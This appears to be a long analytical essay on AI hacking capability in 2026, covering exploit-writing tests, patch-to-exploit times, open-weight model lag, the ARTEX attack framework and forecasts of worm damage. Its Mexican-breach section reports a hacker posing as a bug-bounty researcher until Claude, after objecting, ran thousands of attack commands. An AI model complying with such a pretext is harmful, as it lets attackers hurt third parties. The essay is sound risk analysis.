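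### What the best models can do

Until early 2026, AI models were better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, measured the change using flaws that its model Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits twice. In April 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

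The exploits in this test were not complete attacks on Firefox users. Anthropic had earlier explained that Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which isolates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. The April test repeated that experiment, so the limit presumably applies to Mythos Preview's exploits too.

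Other results went further. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding flaws, lists what Anthropic announced in April, including a chain of four browser vulnerabilities that did break out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview also found and exploited, without human help, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. Like EternalBlue, that exploit attacks a file-sharing service, needs no password and gives complete control of the machine. It has three of the four features of an elite exploit but probably lacks the last, since 10 million machines are unlikely to run that service on FreeBSD.

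Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. This was one of the company's main reasons for giving the model only to selected partners. An attacker would have to combine flaws in this way to match EternalBlue today.

All these results come from a company describing its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found similar progress with different tests. One is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and 32 steps between the first foothold and the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

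AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.

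The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no people were defending the network. AISI also turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings a minimum, because better software around the models or a larger budget could improve the results.

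### From patch to exploit in hours

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the program's files before and after the update and working out what the old version did wrong. This used to take scarce specialists weeks or months. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers spared criminals that work by publishing a finished exploit 31 days after Microsoft's patch. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit by itself, anyone who is slow to install an update is as exposed as Windows users who hadn't patched were in April 2017, even without a leak.

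*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether AI models could turn patches into exploits, using 18 patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, each model got the public code change and two copies of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. It first had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. Then it had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file it should not have been able to reach.

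Mythos Preview produced the crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and an exploit for eight. Anthropic's generally available models did much worse, even with their safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and two older models built one each.

Windows is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The models had to work from the finished program, an automatic reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's public notice about each flaw. Mythos Preview was the only model to build exploits that raised an ordinary user's program to system-level rights. It built eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

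| Case | Time from the patch to a working exploit |
|---|---|
| EternalBlue, 2017 | The exploit already existed; it leaked after 31 days and WannaCry used it after 59 |
| 25 flaws studied by the security company Mandiant, 2020 | A month or more for 16 of them |
| Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products | About two weeks until a public exploit |
| 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview | Under an hour for the first exploit, about 12 hours for the eighth, none for the other ten |
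| 21 Windows patches, Mythos Preview | Less than a week for eight, none for the other 13 |

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with WannaCry's 59 days, but that doesn't measure how long it takes to write an exploit, since the NSA had written EternalBlue years earlier. Mandiant's figures are a better comparison, and against them the time still drops from a month to hours. But that drop applies to less than half of the patches and counts only the fastest of three attempts on each flaw.

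These times matter because patches take longer than that to reach people. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it. The patches in the test were released to users in a new version of Firefox a median of 19 days later. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates on company computers, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11, and many companies are slower.

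Microsoft also publishes a rating of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps companies decide what to patch first. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

None of these exploits could have spread another WannaCry. The Firefox ones worked against a part of the browser that the researchers ran separately, and the Windows ones help only somebody who can already run a program on the machine. EternalBlue worked without the victim visiting a web page or the attacker already having access to the machine. So the $2,000 is not what an exploit like EternalBlue would cost today, especially as the NSA had to find the flaw without a patch to work from.

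Xiao and colleagues conclude that someone without special expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. But their own Firefox run took about 12 hours in a test environment that Anthropic's specialists had built, and hardly anyone outside the company had access to the model, Mythos Preview, at the time. Still, an attacker doesn't need to exploit every patch, and even a few new exploits a month would be many more than the Shadow Brokers supplied.

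### What small models can do

Restricting Mythos Preview achieves little if freely available models can do the same work, and Fort argues that they can do much of it. AISLE isolated the pieces of code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to eight small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text). Results varied more on a subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. One model explained it fully, while another classified the code as secure.

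One objection is that AISLE had done the hard part by choosing the code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the models also got hints, including a description of the vulnerability to look for. Semgrep, which makes code-checking software, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by giving five models the whole file that contained each flaw, eight times per model. None of them found either flaw reliably, but they did much better when shown only the right section of the file. Three of the five were leading closed models, so the test shows a gap between Mythos Preview and everything else available that month more than one between open and closed models.

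Another critic, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the FreeBSD code after the flaw had been fixed, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on the fixed code. Only one correctly reported no vulnerability in all three runs, and three wrongly reported one every time. A model that calls almost any code vulnerable will also flag the flawed code, so the eight successes out of eight are weaker evidence of skill than they seem.

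AISLE responded to the complaint about hints by building a tool that scans entire programs with small models. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, and that it also found new flaws, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new flaws are better evidence because AISLE built the tool after the first flaw was public, which could have influenced the design.

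Fort doesn't claim that small models can build the exploits. When AISLE told the models that the FreeBSD payload was too big for the space available, none came up with Mythos Preview's solution of delivering it in pieces. Several proposed other solutions, but AISLE didn't test them. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. Small, cheap models seem to have acquired a good part of the first skill, with some false alarms, and much less of the second.

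### How far behind are the open models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the weights. The best open-weight models for hacking in 2026 came from Chinese companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

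The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a test network, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't tune them for the tests.

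Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a cyber index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. This newer figure doesn't point to an even narrower gap, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened either, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched the best models of February on the short tasks. But Mythos Preview had appeared in April, and AISI called its results and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

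The clearest evidence on this comes from the next strong open model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models are given 41 flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and have to write an exploit for each. The best closed models got as far as running their own code for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

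Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that open models were advancing quickly while the best closed ones kept a clear lead in long operations. So the lag could be as short as three months for getting through a weakly defended network, or much longer than seven for writing an exploit.

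With the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI gives, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. At the slower pace of 2025, it would do so between October 2026 and February 2027. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that an open Mythos-level model without safeguards would let many moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits.

### Three ways to get hold of a model

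Publishing a model's weights is as permanent as the Shadow Brokers' release, because people can keep using downloaded copies whatever the maker decides later. AISI points out that users who have the weights can often remove a model's trained refusals, and that monitoring and bans work only if the company runs the model itself. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's own tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, AISI asked again.

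A stolen model would be the closest match to what happened to the NSA. The thief would get the newest capability without the months of lag and could remove the safeguards. No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to have become public. Weights are probably harder to smuggle out than hacking tools on a thumb drive because the files are very large, and running them takes expensive hardware. The most likely thieves are states, which would have good reason to keep the model to themselves. Criminals would benefit only if somebody published the model, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's tools, or sold it.

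Stealing access to a model is much easier than stealing its weights. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Achieves 72.4% Success Rate in Generating Browser Sandbox Exploits*, a page on a news aggregator, includes a headline claim that unauthorised users got into Mythos through a contractor. A headline is thin evidence, but the claim resembles the Trenchant case, in which the tools got out through someone who was allowed to use them. Anthropic could shut these users out, however, whereas Trenchant could not recall an exploit from Operation Zero.

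Most people don't need to steal a model because they can pay to use one hosted on the company's own computers. To misuse it, they have to get past its safeguards, usually by lying about their purpose. The company can detect this and close the account, but it may notice only after the attack.

### What wears out and what doesn't

| | Leaked exploits | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
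| What the attacker gets | Finished tools for particular flaws | A limited ability to make new tools | A greater ability, behind safeguards |
| Effect of a patch | Protects every machine that installs it | Closes one flaw and shows the model where it was | Same |
| Can the owner withdraw it? | No | No | Yes, account by account |
| Warning for defenders | 31 days between patch and leak | Months, judging by closed models | None, unless the company delays release |
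| Use to defenders | Testing for unpatched machines | Finding flaws cheaply and privately | Finding more flaws, if the company allows it |

No software patch can disable an open model, but the model may still lose value over time because defenders can use it, or a better one, to find and fix the flaws it can find. In well-maintained software, an old open model could run out of easy targets within a few years. It would stay useful much longer against hospital equipment, factory controls and other machines that rarely get updates.

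Defenders get a longer warning about AI capability than they did about the leaked exploits in 2017, but a less specific one. The NSA could tell Microsoft exactly which flaw to fix. When a closed model becomes capable of hacking, defenders have several months' notice that open models will probably catch up, but they don't know which flaws attackers will choose. AISI describes those months as a window in which to prepare.

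AI hacking capability also offers defenders more than the leaked exploits did in 2017, which were useful to them mainly for testing their own networks. The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports that Mozilla's developers used the model to find and fix 271 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, some of them up to 20 years old. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the official notice credited Claude with only three numbered vulnerabilities. Both figures may be right, since software makers often group many internally found flaws under one number, but the gap makes it hard to judge how many of the 271 were serious.

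Fixing flaws at that rate has a drawback, because a model can turn some patches into exploits within hours. Firefox updates itself, so most of its users will be safe soon after each release. But the same burst of fixes in software that companies update by hand would give attackers more n-days than those companies could keep up with.

Open models help defenders who can't get a restricted one, or who don't want to send their data to another company. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital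 can't. Delangue is right about software that one company updates for everybody, but EternalBlue attacks continued for years after the patch, which supports the critic's point about hospitals.

### How much skill do attackers still need?

The Shadow Brokers' release came without training or people to run an operation. A model can partly supply both, because it can explain a step to a beginner and carry it out. Fort argues that most of the value lies in the system around the model, which directs the model's search and checks its findings. If so, an attacker still needs skill to build that system, unless somebody else publishes one.

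ARTEX, which appeared in the summer of 2026, is a free program that lets AI models carry out a break-in from start to finish. The operator names a target and a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX splits the job among several AI agents, which choose and run existing security tools. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, it contains no model of its own and can connect to Claude, OpenAI's models or open ones such as DeepSeek's. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, said he had meant it for authorised testing.

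ARTEX is the AI case most like the leak. It does for a whole operation what FuzzBunch, the NSA's control panel, did for a single exploit. Criminals also adopted it quickly. Sources date its release to July or August, and the FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August. The developer took down the original on 8 October, but copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition were still spreading in November, according to an FBI warning quoted in Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. By November, Check Point had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet.

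### What attackers have done with AI

The FBI says some intrusions using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, went from choosing the target to gaining high privileges in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists attacks on South Korean financial companies that exposed the data of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used ARTEX against ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, and reached more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers working for the Chinese state.

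Most of the ARTEX installations that the FBI examined ran DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, although the program also works with stronger American ones. The FBI attributes this to the models' low price, adequate ability and lack of visible safeguards. So safeguards seem to push criminals towards weaker models, but the weaker models are good enough for many targets. Some criminals got the stronger ones anyway. Greig cites an Amazon study of a group that stole other people's login keys for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

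ARTEX is good at attacking neglected systems, such as old supplier portals. It makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, and it relies on moving faster than defenders can respond. By contrast, when the NSA used EternalBlue, a supervisor approved each target.

The Israeli start-up Gambit Security discovered the best-documented earlier case, a series of break-ins at Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) says somebody asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find flaws in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and automate the theft of data. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, the hacker pretended to work for a bug bounty programme, under which organisations pay outsiders to report flaws.

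Schneier recounts in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Claude at first objected that the requests looked malicious, but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, so the ban probably came after most of the theft. SC Media reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, issued about 75 per cent of the remote commands.

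The attack hit nine Mexican agencies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports the theft of 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many of the records must be duplicates or belong to people who have died or moved away. Most accounts describe one hacker, but Live Science reports a small group.

The Mexican case suggests that AI did a lot of the work. It doesn't show how much *uplift* the hacker got, meaning how much more they could do with the models than without them. Gambit found that the hacker mixed manual methods with automation, which suggests some existing skill. A skilled hacker might have got into the same nine agencies without AI, but would probably have taken longer.

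### Old methods or new ability?

One view is that AI packages methods hackers already had, making attacks faster and cheaper and letting one person do the work of several, without giving anyone the NSA's abilities. The known cases mostly fit. ARTEX runs existing tools against neglected systems. The hacker in Mexico used models that predate Mythos Preview and could hardly have supplied elite skills. Anthropic says that even Opus 4.6, released towards the end of the campaign, almost never managed to write an exploit by itself.

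The other view is that models are now starting to pass on that ability. The evidence comes mainly from tests, in which Mythos Preview could write exploits that its predecessors could not and the two Astra models broke into a network without a planted way in. One possible sign from outside the laboratory is a summary on Feedbagel, according to which Google had, for the first time, found evidence of hackers using AI to develop a zero-day. If that is right, some attackers have already gone beyond old methods, but the summary doesn't establish who they were or how much of the work the AI did. A state's hackers could have written the exploit without AI.

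The two views are mostly about different models. The attackers in Mexico and most ARTEX users relied on older or cheaper models, while the alarming test results come from the best closed models with their safeguards switched off. So the packaging view better describes attacks up to late 2026, but it gives little indication of what will happen once an open model can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview. A good test would be an attack by someone with few resources, using a new exploit that nobody had sold or published. Outsiders might take years to recognise such an attack, as they did with Buckeye and Jian.

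The distinction matters most for who is in danger. If AI mainly packages old methods, the likely victims are people who don't update their machines, the same group criminals attacked with EternalBlue for years after the patch. They will face more attacks, but the remedy is still to update. If AI lets ordinary criminals exploit unknown flaws, even an organisation that installs every patch on the day it comes out can become a victim.

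## How much harm would follow if AI let many more people build such exploits?

Halstead and Righetti estimate that destructive worms would cost the world an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year if a quarter of individual professional hackers could build elite exploits. That is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which a worm does enormous damage. The estimate is based on two attacks and the judgement of about twenty people, so only its order of magnitude deserves much trust.

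They did the study because hardly anyone had published an account of how AI hacking ability leads to harm. AI companies test whether their models can find flaws and write exploits, but nobody can tell from a high score how much damage to expect.

### Two versions of 2026

Halstead and Righetti compare two versions of 2026. In the first, AI has stopped improving. In the second, researchers found at the end of 2025 that the best AI models enable 25 per cent of individual professional hackers (level 2 on RAND's scale) to find the necessary flaws and write an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They call this "Elite Exploit Uplift", and assume that anyone can download the models and that the models refuse nothing. Subtracting the first version from the second excludes the worms that would have happened anyway.

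They made their own estimates and also ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) responded in July and August 2025. Anthropic then published a report on the misuse of its models, and a second round in December 2025 and January 2026 let participants revise their answers. The superforecasters responded again, but only four experts did.

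Every respondent received a 16-page abridged version of an early draft of the study, which left out Halstead and Righetti's own probability estimates to avoid influencing the answers. The summer questions covered the overall risk and the separate steps that lead to a worm, while the winter questions covered only the steps.

### Able and willing

To release a destructive worm, someone has to build the exploit, write the spreading code and the payload, and want to go through with it. The table gives estimates for each of these, assuming twelve months of work and no further progress in AI. Each cell lists the percentages from the authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster, in that order.

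| Level | Can build an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would release the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hobbyist hackers | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| 2. Individual professional hackers | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| 3. Criminal groups and similar | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| 4. Some leading cyber states | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
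| 5. The most capable states | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

All three groups think building the exploit is the harder job, and often much harder for hackers and gangs. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own figures towards the survey's wherever they had little evidence, including for the gangs' chances in both columns.

Halstead and Righetti and the superforecasters disagree widely about how willing attackers would be to cause destruction on the scale of a country. Halstead and Righetti base their view of criminal gangs on the historical record. Some gangs could write worms between 1998 and 2008, and none is known to have released one that it expected to cause that much destruction. The superforecasters may have reasoned that among hundreds of groups, some of them terrorist organisations, at least one would be reckless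 enough. The record supports Halstead and Righetti on criminal gangs, but it is weak evidence about terrorists, because nobody knows whether any terrorist group could write such a worm.

The experts' estimate of 35 per cent a year for the most capable states is hard to believe. Those states could probably have released a destructive worm in any year since 1998, so a rate of 35 per cent would have produced about nine by 2023, but there was only one, NotPetya. Relations between the great powers may be worse now than the average over that period, but probably not nine times worse. Also, only four experts answered this question.

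### When amateurs wrote worms

Everybody's near-certainty about hobbyists and professional hackers is based on evidence from around 2000. Johansmeyer's list of cyber disasters includes 17 worms, 13 of them from 1999 to 2004. Individuals wrote at least three of those 13 and probably another five.

ILOVEYOU, which arrived by email in 2000 and corrupted documents, infected about 50 million machines. Calleja and colleagues estimated in 2018 that it took two person-weeks of work. Sasser, which spread in 2004 without anyone having to click on anything, infected between 500,000 and a million machines, and they estimated that it took two person-months.

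Only two of the 13, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, damaged data. Most of the others clogged networks with traffic, switched off antivirus software or hijacked machines to send spam. So plenty of people in that period were willing to release a worm, but fewer set out to destroy strangers' files. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine worms from individuals with destructive motives in those years, though they acknowledge that the higher number may include some whose makers foresaw the damage but did not intend it.

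Security then improved, largely in response. In 2003 Microsoft started releasing patches on a regular schedule and introduced an email filter. In 2004 it turned updates on by default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 per cent. The average effort needed to write malware also rose, from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018, according to Calleja and colleagues.

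Halstead and Righetti conclude that the amateurs lost the ability to cause a large outbreak but not the desire. That is probably right for most of them, but the desire may have weakened too. A hacker who wants to prove his skill can now earn up to $1 million from a software maker for reporting the right flaw, without risking prison.

### One line of the sum

The calculation for individual professional hackers is short. With the authors' medians, the chance that they release a destructive worm in a given year is:

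- without the AI uplift, 0.1% × 8% × 85% = about 0.007%, or one year in 15,000
- with it, 25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7%, or one year in 59

The entire 250-fold increase comes from the ability to build the exploit. If such a worm did $10 billion of damage, as NotPetya probably did, the expected cost would rise from about $700,000 to $170 million a year. If it did $150 billion, the expected cost would rise from $10 million to about $2.6 billion a year.

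In the full model, Halstead and Righetti repeat this for all five levels and allow AI to help the other levels too. If *p* is the chance for a level, multiplying the five values of (1 − *p*) gives the chance that nobody attacks, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does. Adding the five chances instead would count a year with two attackers twice. The model also uses ranges instead of single numbers, with values drawn from each range at random many times, and it counts only the first worm of the year, since that worm might lead either to better security or to imitators.

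The study uses a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion, but elsewhere it sets the lower limit for a worm released today at $10 billion. The average depends most on the upper limit, so the difference between the two lower limits matters less.

Multiplying the medians in the table only roughly approximates the full model, but it shows what drives the results. Without further AI progress, the yearly chance of a destructive worm comes out at about 4 per cent using the authors' figures, 26 per cent using the superforecasters' and 38 per cent using the experts'. Nearly all of this risk comes from states and gangs.

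Raising only the professional hackers' ability to 25 per cent adds a point or two to the authors' and superforecasters' estimates. It adds nothing to the experts' estimate, because their median estimate of the chance that such a hacker could do the rest of the work is zero. By their estimates, AI that helps only with exploits would make no difference at level 2.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether AI also helps with the rest of the work. Halstead and Righetti think it probably would, since writing exploits and writing worms both depend on programming ability. If the 8 per cent rose to 50, the yearly chance would be 10.6 per cent instead of 1.7, and the expected cost at $10 billion a worm would be about $1 billion a year. Fifty per cent is only an illustration, but 8 per cent looks too low for this scenario, because the ARTEX attacks showed that existing models already do much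 of the ordinary work of a break-in.

### How many people would do it?

The model also miscounts the hackers who could build an elite exploit. In the scenario, 25 per cent of individual professional hackers could do so. The survey's respondents put the number of such hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so 2,500 to 25,000 of them would be capable. But Halstead and Righetti assume that everybody on a level is equally capable, so their model instead has a 25 per cent chance that all of these hackers can build one and a 75 per cent chance that none can.

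The two readings give very different answers. If ten professional hackers were willing to release a destructive worm, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance (25% × 8%) of being able to, the chance that at least one would succeed is 18 per cent, about ten times the figure above.

Nobody succeeded in 2017, which limits how many willing hackers there can be. EternalBlue was free, so each one had only to do the rest of the work, with an 8 per cent chance of success. If ten had tried, there would have been a 43 per cent chance that they all failed. With a hundred, that chance would have been about one in 4,000. The real number of willing hackers could be higher than this suggests, though, because they had only a few months before most machines were patched. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect it might have been better to include the number of actors in the model.

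### What the respondents expected

The direct questions avoid these problems, since people could take account of whatever they liked.

| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, no AI progress | About 12% | 5% |
| The same, with the uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, no AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
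| The same, with the uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The risk rises three- to fivefold on every measure. Respondents said this is because individual hackers are very numerous and show less restraint than states. Some thought less skilled attackers were also more likely to cause a catastrophe by accident, through poor targeting.

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the respondents' dollar amounts. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only destructive worms since 2009 to have cost at least $1 billion, and together they cost about $11 billion, which is less than $1 billion a year. The respondents' totals for a world without AI progress are more than ten times that. Smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest ones should account for most of the damage.

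The multiples may be more reliable than the totals, because someone who overestimates both versions of 2026 by the same factor still gets the ratio right. Applied to the historical figure of about $1 billion a year, the estimated increases in total damage would add $2 billion to $4 billion, which is within the model's range. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because many of the same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same 16 pages.

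Experts within each group also disagreed widely. Some gave states such as North Korea a 1 to 5 per cent chance of being able to build an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50 per cent. The model's 90 per cent ranges span a factor of 10 to 100. Halstead and Righetti recruited whichever experts were available, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, and OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Another NotPetya would cause about $10 billion of harm, which is ten times California's threshold and a tenth of OpenAI's.

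### Would the estimates have predicted 2017?

For a few months in 2017, anyone could download an elite exploit, so the leak is a rough test of the model. Setting the first column of the estimates to 100 per cent for everyone shows what the model predicts from the other two columns.

| Destructive worm within a year of such a leak | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster | What happened |
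|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hackers or gangs (levels 1–3) | 9% | 3% | 49% | None |
| From a state like North Korea (level 4) | 4% | 31% | 17% | WannaCry |
| From one of the most capable states (level 5) | 3% | 34% | 5% | NotPetya |

The lack of a criminal worm fits the authors' and the experts' estimates well, and by the superforecasters' estimates it was about as likely as not. The two state worms are harder to explain, because the chance of both occurring was about 0.1 per cent by the authors' estimates, 0.8 per cent by the superforecasters' and 11 per cent by the experts'.

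This test is unfair in some respects. The forecasts were for 2026, and Russia and North Korea may have learned by now that worms can harm their own interests. NotPetya hit Russian companies too, and North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from worms. Russia was also already attacking Ukraine when the tools leaked.

But Halstead and Righetti also mention what may be a better explanation, that states save their own elite exploits for spying and lose nothing by using the leaked ones. If AI made elite exploits plentiful, states would have less reason to save them. Yet the formula for the added risk uses the same willingness to use exploits with and without the uplift. That probably makes the forecast too low for states, the only actors known to have turned the leaked exploits into destructive worms.

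### The defenders' share of the benefit

The formula also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which makes the forecast too high. Halstead and Righetti discuss defence separately and expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a better model is released. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, but does much less to get patches installed. After six to twelve months, new software that its makers have checked with AI starts to replace the old. Halstead and Righetti think AI could raise or lower the risk in the longer term. The forecast increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year may therefore fit the first year or so better than later years.

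Lohn (2025), a researcher at Georgetown University, also avoids a single answer on whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, because he finds the field too varied. For *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, he collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 more general claims about cyber conflict, then considered how AI would affect each one. He lists 44 effects, which he calls preliminary. He also notes that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by six orders of magnitude, much more than Halstead and Righetti's ranges.

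Patching has probably become faster since 2017. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users installed a patch within about 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users now install 90 per cent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. Faster patching would leave fewer machines open to a worm like WannaCry, which used a flaw Microsoft had already fixed, but it wouldn't help against a worm built on a zero-day.

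### Worms that carry their own AI

Halstead and Righetti consider only worms whose code stays the same after release. WannaCry's fixed code made it easier to fight, because a weakness researchers found in one copy was present in all of them. A worm carrying an AI model might rewrite itself to avoid detection, or find a different way into each machine. Reviewers of the study raised this possibility, and Halstead and Righetti accept that such worms might become dangerous before AI can build elite exploits.

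Anthropic gave a related warning in October 2026. *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company found small models could set up inference servers, the programs that run an AI model and answer requests to it, on different kinds of hardware. A worm that depends on a hosted model stops working when the provider closes the account, and a large model needs computers that most victims don't own. But a worm with a small model could perhaps run it on the machines it infects.

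But setting up a server is much easier than breaking into one. Small models are still poor at writing exploits, so a worm of this kind would probably rely on known flaws and stolen passwords, and do the most harm to devices that rarely get updates. The forecast of $1 billion to $10 billion doesn't cover such a worm, because it wouldn't need an elite exploit.

### Other uses for an elite exploit

The forecast also covers only worms. With many more exploits, criminals would presumably do more of the mining, theft and extortion that followed the 2017 leak, and gangs would have a new way into organisations that install every patch. Halstead and Righetti say espionage could add further costs, which they don't estimate. There is no good total of the past harm from ordinary crime to extrapolate from.

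A hacker who builds an elite exploit can sell it instead of using it in a worm. Brokers who supply governments pay between $1 million and $7 million, which is a good reason to sell. Halstead and Righetti point out that if individual hackers could build such exploits, so many would be for sale that prices would collapse. Instead, the highest price offered by one broker, Crowdfense, has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. A sharp fall would be an early sign that many more people had begun building these exploits, and it would remove much of the financial reason for keeping them out of worms.

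### When it might happen

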